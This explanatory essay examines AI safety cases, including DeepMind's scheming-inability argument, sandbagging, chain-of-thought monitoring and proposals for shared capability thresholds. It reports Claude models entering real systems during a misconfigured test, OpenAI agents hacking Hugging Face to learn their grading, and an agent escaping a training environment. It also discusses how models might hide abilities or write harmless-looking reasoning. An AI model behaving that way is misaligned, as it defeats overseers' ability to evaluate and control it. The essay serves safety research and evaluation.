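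Suppose a developer worries that a novice could use its model to break into a hospital's network. The developer can't test this on a real hospital, so it builds a practice network with similar weaknesses and fewer defenses. If the model fails there, even with good tools and plenty of attempts, it would probably fail at the hospital too. This inference works only because the practice network is easier to attack, since a model could fail on a harder network and still succeed at the hospital.

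Any step in this argument could be wrong. Suppose the developer is 90 percent sure of each of four things: that its risk models cover the real dangers, that its proxy tasks are no harder than a real attack, that its testers drew out the model's full ability, and that they scored the results correctly. If the four are independent, the developer can be only about 66 percent sure that all of them hold (0.9^4). The model might be harmless even if one of them fails, but the developer could no longer rely on this argument to conclude that.

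### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developer did not intend. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when the company used it internally, even if the model was misaligned.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes an argument with two parts. Google DeepMind claims first that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, the same two abilities that the company's safety framework covers, and second that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. If both claims are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by scheming.

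Google DeepMind set its threshold for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees to do the same. It set the threshold for situational awareness at only a "basic" level, citing other researchers. It was concerned that a model might sabotage the company's code, research or decisions.

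To show that the model lacked these abilities, Google DeepMind wrote five stealth challenges and 11 situational awareness challenges. The situational awareness challenges tested whether a model would work out facts about its own setup and use them to remove limits on what it could do. The company compared the model's stealth results with those of a few people. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the 11 on situational awareness. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached a critical level in any of the areas it tests.

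If the challenges were a random sample of the situations a scheming model might face, two successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate between about 5 and 85 percent, and two in 11 with a rate between about 2 and 52 percent. These ranges are only a rough guide because Google DeepMind chose its challenges deliberately. With so few challenges, the safety case depends heavily on how well the company chose them.

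A safety case is stronger if the harm requires two abilities, provided that the tests for them don't fail together. Suppose each set of tests has a 10 percent chance of missing an ability that the model has. If the two sets are independent, the chance of missing both abilities is 1 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the model underperformed on all the tests, the chance of missing both rises to about 6 percent, mostly because of that shared cause.

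### What six reviewers found

Barrett's team of six reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. Reviewers search an argument for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt one of its steps. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind beyond asking what the main claim meant and sending the company a draft.

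For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the support on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They published no numerical estimates, because the necessary probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Ability | Support for "the model doesn't reliably show this ability on these tests" | Support for "the model lacks this ability in deployment" |
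|---|---|---|
| Stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Moderate | Weak |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate | Weak |

A developer deciding whether to use the model needs the claim in the last column, but Barrett and colleagues thought, for several reasons, that the results gave it little support.

Google DeepMind mostly tested the language model by itself, whereas its employees would use it with tools, stored memory and instructions. The reviewers' own diagram of a deployed system had 11 components, including the people who assign and review its work, and Google DeepMind's tests covered one of them. A model that can't work out where it is running during a test may find this in its instructions once deployed, so the whole system can have more situational awareness than the model showed.

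The reviewers also found the situational awareness tests narrow, and the pass mark for them seemed arbitrary. They thought the five stealth tests overlapped enough to amount to fewer than five distinct tests. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that its human comparisons were few and noisy, that its challenges might be too hard or too specific, and that the model might have been sandbagging. The reviewers objected that the company neither estimated these risks nor explained why it could accept them.

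Their most general objection was that the tests "observe behaviour in specific tasks", while the safety claim concerns "the absence of dangerous internal capabilities". Drawing on experience in other industries, they concluded that behavioral tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works.

The reviewers also doubted that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got through the ordinary controls without anyone having to be stealthy.

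CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe harm. Both were also accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was mainly concerned with scheming. But Google DeepMind's main claim, that the model could not cause severe harm at all, was much broader than its argument. A narrower claim about scheming would have avoided part of this objection.

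### How far the objections go

Whether Google DeepMind measured the wrong kind of thing depends on what a capability is. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model lacks stealth if it would not reliably succeed at being stealthy when it tried. This is still a claim about behavior, but it covers untested situations and attempts that the model may not have made. So the gap that Barrett and colleagues identify in their complaint about internal capabilities is between 16 challenges and everything the model might do at work. Evidence about the model's internals could help close this gap, and so could more realistic tests of the whole system.

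Google DeepMind's defenders can also say that the reviewers applied the wrong standard. The reviewers judged the case as support for a decision to deploy a model, although they could not tell whether the company had used it that way or published it as research. The evidence is mixed, since the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public description of the model, cites the case, but the company's framework later called its approach to misalignment exploratory. If the case was research, it is unfair to criticize it for lacking the hazard lists and numerical risk targets required of an aircraft maker. The ratings in the table would hold either way, because they concern how much the test results support the claims.

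The reviewers called the case unusually explicit for a public document of its kind, praised Google DeepMind for releasing its tests, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They saw only what the company had published, so some of what they found missing may exist inside Google.

One of their demands, proof that the model wasn't sandbagging, was too strong because nobody knows how to prove this about a frontier model. A more reasonable demand is evidence that sandbagging was unlikely, such as a retest after further training.

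Google DeepMind also could not have replaced its tests with an inspection of the model's internals. An argument about stealth would have to cover many kinds of long tasks, but researchers can so far trace only parts of what a model does on short ones.

But a developer can offer evidence besides behavioral tests and interpretability. Barrett and colleagues point out that nobody in aviation, nuclear power or medical devices treats testing the product as sufficient. Companies must also show that they have sound processes for designing, checking and changing it. An AI developer could report who reviews a model's work, how often those reviewers catch planted errors, and who can shut the model down. None of this is evidence about the model's mechanism, so a safety case that needs more than behavioral tests may not need interpretability.

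Google DeepMind's argument already depended on such evidence, because it assumed that overseeing the model would work about as well as overseeing employees. Barrett and colleagues noticed that this made it partly a control argument, a safety case that relies on safeguards to stop a model that tries to do harm. They doubted the comparison with employees because models work faster than people, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and reviewers get tired of checking their output. Google DeepMind had also raised some of these doubts. Better tests of the model's stealth would not settle these doubts, which are about the people and software doing the checking.

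An inability argument also becomes weaker over time. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. During that time, its staff would be trying to improve the models' planning and their understanding of the setting they work in, because customers want both, but these improvements could also make a model better at scheming. The reviewers wanted the company to state in advance what result would end the case.

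### When the model may have a reason to fail

For weapons and cyberattacks, the threat is a user who tries to get the model's best performance. Testers can try to do the same. If they try as hard as an attacker would, their results are a fair guide to what an attacker could get.

This reasoning does not hold for scheming, because the possible adversary is the model taking the test. A misaligned model, which the test is supposed to find, might better achieve its goals if its developer thinks it is harmless, so it has a reason to fail deliberately.

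In an invented example, a developer might have built any of 1,000 models, given what it knows before testing. Of these, 200 can scheme successfully. Twenty of those 200 are misaligned and deliberately fail every test. The other 180 do their best, and the tests detect the ability in 90 percent of them.

| Kind of model (illustrative) | Before the tests | Among those that fail the tests |
|---|---|---|
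| Lacks the ability | 800 | 800 |
| Has the ability and does its best | 180 | 18 |
| Has the ability and deliberately fails | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 838 |

The tests reduce the share of models that have the ability from 20 percent to 4.5 percent (38 out of 838). But the share that are both capable and misaligned rises slightly, from 2 percent to 2.4 percent (20 out of 838), because the tests removed only models that were not hiding the ability. On these assumptions, a test that doesn't find the ability is good evidence that the model lacks it, but doesn't lower the probability that the model is both capable and misaligned.

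The assumption that every misaligned model hides its ability perfectly is pessimistic. Underperforming undetected takes some of the stealth and situational awareness that the tests look for, so a model with very little of either might be caught. But Google DeepMind can't rely too heavily on this argument, because its evidence that the model has little stealth comes from the same tests. Getting an answer wrong on purpose is also easier than sabotaging a company unnoticed. A model could be capable of the first but far too weak for the second. Such a model would be harmless for now, but its test results would already be unreliable.

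Behavioral methods can detect some of the models that hide the ability. If further training revealed it in 16 of the 20 hidden models, 4 would remain among 822, or about 0.5 percent. The experiments with password-locked models give some reason to hope for this, though those models may have been unusually easy to unlock.

Another approach is to argue that the model can't plan to fail a test without writing down its reasoning. In an earlier assessment of one of its models, Anthropic claimed that the model had limited ability to do complex reasoning without writing it down. If that is right, a model that decided to fail a difficult test would probably leave signs of it in its chain of thought, so a low score without such signs is less likely to be deliberate. This claim about mechanism supports the behavioral evidence, but it becomes weaker as models get better at reasoning without writing.

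### Scheming or role-play?

Researchers have reported that some models deceive their testers or try to avoid shutdown in experiments. Critics doubt that these experiments show the models have goals of their own. In a typical test, researchers give a model a goal, show it that someone is about to interfere, and watch what it does. Stories about rogue AI often begin the same way, so the model may be continuing such a story.

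*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes such as Nim Chimpsky. It argues that the earlier researchers saw human traits in animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, want researchers on scheming to avoid these mistakes, but they don't conclude that models can't scheme.

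Their criticism applies to claims about what models are inclined to do. An inability argument is appealing largely because it avoids this dispute. The developer claims that the model couldn't cause severe harm whatever its goals were. Once a developer can no longer claim inability, it has to argue about the model's inclinations, and then it matters how to interpret a model that lies in a test.

People worried about scheming often reply that sabotage does the same damage if the model is playing a part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four clear examples, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the open internet. The instructions did not make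 the intrusions any less harmful to the systems' owners.

The reply is right about harm, but the distinction is still useful because the two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model attacks real systems only when its instructions describe a simulation, better isolation and more accurate instructions should prevent most attacks. If it would also attack systems it knew were real, those measures would help much less. Developers need to know which explanation is right to choose safeguards, and a transcript of the attack may fit both.

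Anthropic faced this problem in its account of the incidents. In a letter to Congress, the company blamed the configuration error and played down the idea that Claude had misaligned goals, but it later walked the letter back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. A configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it carried on if there were signs that the systems were real.

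Role-play is a less natural explanation of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company to find out how they were being graded. The agents seem to have been trying to get a better score, which explains the hack without a story about rogue AI or a long-term plan. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between the view common in cybersecurity and that of AI safety researchers, who they note have largely treated such incidents as an alignment crisis.

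The incidents also show that a developer can easily overlook behavior that has already happened, so a safety case that cites a clean record depends on how thoroughly the developer searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed these in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth case among them, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

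### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic has moved away from relying on models' inability alone. Its policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI systems won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic says this argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers should probably add monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive people.

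Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes this kind of mixed argument. It starts with inability, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that the models are very unlikely to have severe unknown misalignment that would affect their behavior in most situations. It also argues that safeguards would limit the damage if these claims were wrong.

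Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim about unknown misalignment: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of how those models behave. Only the last is behavioral evidence about the current models. The way Anthropic trained them is evidence about mechanism, because it bears on what goals they could have acquired.

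The combined strength of four reasons depends on whether they could all be wrong together. Suppose a developer starts with a 20 percent chance that its model has hidden misalignment, and makes four observations that are each three times as likely if the model is aligned. If the observations are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. If they all rest on one assumption and so count as a single observation, it falls only to about 8 percent. Anthropic's four reasons come from different sources, which helps, but a new kind of misalignment that its researchers don't know how to recognize could undermine several of them.

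Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. It also says that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that those abilities could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the February rating was "very low".

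METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

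Despite the evidence Anthropic had added, its reviewers still relied on the models' limited capabilities. This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but less so about their successors, because developers are working to remove those limits.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Anthropic has since announced fuller access for METR staff. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case had less to work with. Both reviews are therefore more like careful readings of an argument than independent tests of a model.

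Tests of a model's inclinations have a problem similar to sandbagging. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. A high score for honesty could come from an honest model or from one that has learned what honesty tests look like, much as 90 correct answers could come from the general model or the recall model.

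### What interpretability contributes now

Interpretability could help because it fails for different reasons than behavioral tests do. A model that recognizes a test can change its answers, but it may not be able to change the internal activity that accompanies that recognition. Developers therefore have a reason to examine a model's internals, even with crude tools.

In the example with 1,000 models, 20 hidden ones remained among the 838 that failed the tests. If an inspection of internals exposed a quarter of these and raised no false alarms, which is a generous assumption, 15 would remain among 833. Their share would fall from 2.4 percent to 1.8 percent, a modest gain from a weak tool, though the original tests had achieved none.

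Interpretability currently plays a supporting role. In the earlier assessment that discussed reasoning without writing, Anthropic argued that its model could not undermine the company's alignment tests. It gave seven kinds of evidence, one of which it called "exploratory interpretability investigations". The others included the model's unreliability on complex tasks, tests of its ability to commit sabotage, checks on whether its written reasoning was faithful, and exercises with models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic used the same seven headings in a broader risk report, and separately considered whether sandbagging could have distorted its assessment of the model's capabilities. None of the eight main claims in the August report is about a model's internals.

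"Exploratory" seems the right word for checks of a model's internals. Researchers can look for signs of known problems, such as internal activity that goes with recognizing a test, and a clear sign would be a strong reason to distrust a low score. Finding no sign is much weaker evidence, because current tools reveal only part of what a model computes and nobody knows what every form of scheming would look like in its internal activity. An inability argument needs this weaker evidence because it has to show that something is absent.

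For now, a behavioral inability argument is strongest when the concern is human misuse, the proxy tasks are clearly easier than the real task, and the model fails them by a wide margin after serious elicitation. Such a case could reasonably support a decision for a few months. When the concern is that the model would hide its capabilities, failed tests need support from evidence the model can't change by answering differently. The developer's training records and oversight that has caught planted sabotage could each provide some of that evidence. Interpretability can add a little now and might add much more later.

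Developers may not be able to wait for that. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates a time when AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments and are good at manipulating evidence. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether this makes their key evidence suspect. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

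## How could mechanism be written into a threshold, and at what cost?

Developers can already learn a little about how a model produces its answers, and they may soon learn much more. Someone drafting a capability threshold has to decide whether developers may use that knowledge to clear a model with a high score or to flag one with a low score.

### Four designs

Under a *reasoning requirement*, a model crosses the threshold only if it solves laboratory problems by general reasoning. The general model therefore crosses it, but the recall model doesn't, however dangerous its memorized cases are. The developer would also have to determine whether each high-scoring model reasons or recalls, and nobody can yet do this reliably for answers as long as laboratory advice.

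A *fresh-test threshold* keeps the definition behavioral but counts only questions the model can't have seen. The recall model gets 40 of these right and stays below the pass mark of 85, while the general model gets 88 and crosses it. Nobody has to look inside either model, but a model that averages 88 percent on such questions would still score below 85 on about one 100-question test in seven. With 400 questions and the same 85 percent pass mark, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time, but experts would have to write 400 new questions whenever the old ones leaked into training data. The threshold also leaves out familiar questions, on which the recall model still scores 90. If an attacker's problems are mostly familiar, the developer needs to count those too.

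Under a *one-way rule*, mechanistic evidence can raise concern about a model but never lower it. If researchers found signs that a model scoring 60 had worked out the right answers to many of the questions it got wrong, the developer would have to treat it as having crossed the threshold. Finding near-copies of the questions in the recall model's training data would not bring that model below the threshold, so both original models start out above it. The recall model can get below it only through behavior, by doing badly on new questions.

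If evidence about a model's internals can only add to a company's obligations, the company can't avoid safeguards with a claim about internals that outsiders can't check. But each added check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs ten independent checks and each wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models, about 40 percent of harmless models will fail at least one. The rule also gives companies a reason not to study their models' internals, so regulators would probably have to require the studies.

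A *two-way rule* allows mechanistic evidence to count in either direction if it meets a standard of proof set in advance. The general model crosses the threshold. The recall model might stay below it based on evidence from its training data and internals, before anyone had written new questions. An independent reviewer would have to judge whether the evidence met the standard.

| Design | Recall model | General model | Main cost |
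|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning requirement | Below, however useful its memories are | Above | Misses dangerous recall; hard to apply |
| Fresh-test threshold | Below, with 40 right | Above, with 88 right | Constant supply of new questions |
| One-way rule | Above, until it fails a fresh test | Above | False alarms; a reason not to look |
| Two-way rule | Below, if the evidence meets the standard | Above | Needs a high standard and an independent judge |

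### When mechanism changes the decision

How high the standard should be depends on the stakes. Suppose safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and prevent all the harm a model would do. Without them, a model with a general ability would do 100 units of expected harm. The developer doesn't know whether its model's high score comes from a general ability or only from recall.

If mere recall would do 10 units of harm, the developer should pay for safeguards either way, because both 10 and 100 are more than 1. Learning the mechanism could not change the decision, so there is no reason to spend money finding out.

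Now suppose recall alone would do only 0.1 units of harm. If p is the chance that the ability is general, the expected harm without safeguards is 100p + 0.1(1 − p). This is greater than 1 when p is more than 0.9/99.9, or about 0.9 percent, so the developer can skip the safeguards only if it is more than 99 percent sure that the model relies on recall.

The evidence this takes depends on how likely a general ability seemed to begin with.

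| Initial chance that the ability is general | Decision without more evidence | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Apply safeguards | 110 times as likely from a recall model as from a general one |
| 20% | Apply safeguards | 27.5 times as likely from a recall model |
| 5% | Apply safeguards | 5.8 times as likely from a recall model |
| 0.5% | Don't apply them | 1.8 times as likely from a general model |

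Finding near-copies of the questions in the training data would be much too weak as evidence in the first two rows, because a general model may also have been trained on them without relying on them. Suppose every recall model had near-copies in its training data, and so did half of all general models. Finding them would then be only twice as likely with a recall model, and would lower the chance of a general ability from 20 percent to about 11 percent.

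A check of the model's internals would have to be very accurate to be useful. In a group of 1,000 models, 200 might have a general ability and 800 might rely on recall. A check that correctly clears 90 percent of the recall models but wrongly clears 10 percent of the general ones would clear 740 models, 20 of them general. That is 2.7 percent, down from 20 percent in the whole group, but still high enough that the developer should apply safeguards to all 740, as it would have without the check.

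If the check wrongly cleared only 1 percent of the general models, it would clear 722 models, 2 of them general. The developer would save 722 units on safeguards and accept 272 units of expected harm, 200 of them from those two models. The average net gain would be 0.45 units per model, so the check would be worth running if it cost less than that. Someone who cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about averages might still refuse to use it.

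A fresh behavioral test can do better than this. A model that gets 88 percent of questions right has almost no chance of getting only 40 out of 100 if it is trying. The test's weakness is sandbagging. If more than about 3.6 percent of general models would deliberately fail the new questions, a low score would be too weak as evidence to reverse the decision in the 20 percent row.

The last row of the table supports the one-way rule. Even weak evidence of a general ability can be enough to persuade a developer to apply safeguards it was inclined to omit. A developer that has decided to apply them needs much stronger evidence against a general ability to reverse that decision, unless such an ability was already very unlikely.

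All of this assumes honest estimates of the harms. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk may create an incentive for artificially low estimates, and the figure of 0.1 would be an obvious target. If recall alone would really do 2 units of harm, the developer should always apply safeguards. It makes sense to find out first what an attacker could do with the memorized material alone. It is worth asking whether the model also has a general ability only if the attacker could do very little.

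### Deciding before the evidence is in

Companies have had to make this kind of decision without knowing how capable their models were. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections, the second of the safety levels then in use, to Claude Opus 4, while saying it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required them for any model that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which criticizes the company, quotes Anthropic describing the step as a "precautionary and provisional action".

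Anthropic had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections. But it had already begun building them because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They included software that checks prompts and answers for weapons-related content in real time, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the weights.

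Anthropic limited the downsides by aiming the protections narrowly. They were meant to stop long, step-by-step help with weapons, not to block single, widely available facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic still expected some false alarms and a moderate increase in computing costs, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

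Evidence about mechanism is less valuable when safeguards cost less. In the invented example, halving the cost of safeguards to 0.5 lowers the break-even chance of a general ability from 0.9 percent to 0.4 percent. The developer would then need stronger evidence of recall to go without safeguards, and would save less by doing so.

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. OpenAI paused some work, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened security around its weights, and set up monitors to read its chain of thought whenever it worked as an agent, including during training. The company confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold 25 days later, on September 1.

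Because of those precautions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of this delay and disruption would have been unnecessary if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. OpenAI had the controls in place for most of a month before it was sure it needed them.

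Neither company quantified its doubt. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 1 percent chance or a 60 percent chance, and in the invented example both would justify safeguards. The phrase works well when the harm is large and the safeguards impose little burden. It would be a poor guide when the considerations on each side are more evenly matched, as in deciding whether to stop developing a model.

Both companies acted before they knew how the model got its results. When OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the attacks in ExploitBench, it wrote a new test and did not cite the suspicion as a reason to relax its controls. A developer following the one-way rule would do roughly the same, although OpenAI's framework doesn't contain such a rule.

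### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30, 2026 post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes a different role for mechanism. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, becomes relative to people. It says these limits should loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are good enough before they go past each capability threshold.

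*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It points to its own experience in September, when an agent broke out of a closed training environment and the company paused training and evaluation of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost".

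The proposal's measure of progress is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict an enormous amount of text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI published its own scores for the first time. On the company's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass them until they understand their models'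 behavior and have better tools for monitoring it.

The interest in monitoring comes from OpenAI's growing difficulty in monitoring its own models' reasoning. The company once reported that this reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that the company's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

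Astra prompted a public argument about this the week it was released. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". In 2025, he and about 40 other researchers had asked developers to measure how well people could monitor their models, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

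### Is it a threshold on mechanism?

How well people can monitor a model depends partly on its mechanism. A monitor that reads the chain of thought works only if the model's important reasoning appears there, and the experiments on faithfulness show that it often doesn't. But the quality of the monitor also matters. Suppose a company plants 100 attempts at sabotage and its monitor catches 60. If a new monitor that also reads the model's internal activity catches 97, the company may pass the threshold with the same model. Google DeepMind's old Level 2 for instrumental reasoning worked in a similar way.

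The proposal also leaves open whether the model's ability to reason has to be general. Its test is whether people can see what the model is doing. In the running example, the general model may have to write out a long diagnosis, which gives a monitor plenty to read, while the recall model can answer at once. If monitors relied on written reasoning, the recall model could be harder to monitor, even though its ability is narrower.

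For weapons advice, this difference would hardly matter, because the answer itself is the dangerous part and a monitor can read it either way. Monitoring a model's reasoning is mainly useful against sabotage, where each action may look innocent until someone knows what it is for. A limit based on monitoring therefore can't replace the biological thresholds.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis of the post, separates two judgments: a score could show when a model needs extra scrutiny, and reviewers would then have to decide whether people can monitor it well enough. On that reading, capability still determines when a model reaches the threshold, and the developer must then show that monitoring is an adequate safeguard before going further. The proposal is therefore a condition on safeguards, with mechanism as part of the evidence. This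 is close to what Anthropic and Google DeepMind already do when they consider a model's propensities after it has crossed a threshold.

If OpenAI instead meant that a model crosses the threshold when people can no longer monitor it, the threshold would be much closer to one defined by mechanism. The company would probably still test for it behaviorally, by planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor caught.

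### Gaming the measures

A rule that rewards readable reasoning could make the reasoning less trustworthy. Pachocki explains that OpenAI has tried not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. If a company could continue development only when its monitors gave good results, it would be tempted to train for those results. A model might then learn to write reasoning that looks harmless while the important computation happened elsewhere. A company could cause this unintentionally by keeping whichever version of a model did best with the monitor.

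An agreement could forbid training on the chain of thought, but developers can't entirely avoid it when reasoning and supervised messages overlap. Testers could also keep their planted attempts secret and change them often, as they do with test questions. That would make it harder to train a model for the test, though a model that recognized a planted attempt could still behave differently.

Perplexity has a different weakness. It describes a model before the further training that makes it a useful assistant or a good reasoner, so it misses much of the capability that matters. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from this further training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would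 have held back very little of that progress.

Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so scores from different companies are hard to compare. A model that had memorized the test text would predict it almost perfectly, so testers need text that no model has seen, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount. However, as a METR employee pointed out in response to the essay, perplexity reflects improvements in efficiency that a limit on training compute would miss.

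Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair complaint about movable limits whose starting point nobody has specified, but it is too harsh on the second principle, since a duty to demonstrate safeguards could be demanding.

### Who would check?

Constantin notes that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. McKee's *Who Can Say No?* (2026) tests any claim that people control an AI system by asking who outside the organization checks its decisions and what they can do if they disagree. A checkable answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a means of stopping the system that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's proposal has none of these yet. McKee also wants companies to publish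 how long they take to build a system and how long anyone takes to check it.

Monitoring is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. OpenAI has hidden its models' full chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model, partly to avoid pressure to train on them and partly to stop competitors from copying its models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have to give regulators five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Those samples may include none of the reasoning, and five is far too few to test a monitor. To be 95 percent confident that a monitor misses no more than 1 percent of planted attempts, an assessor would need to see it catch about 300 without a miss, and the result would apply only to attempts like the planted ones.

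Pachocki suggests that developers could check each other's safety claims, and that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared standards. Rival companies have the expertise but also a commercial interest in the result, and OpenAI would have to show them reasoning that it now hides, partly from competitors. Independent auditors would be better if they could run their own planted attempts on the real system, read the reasoning behind any that the monitor missed, and report failures without the company being able to overrule them.
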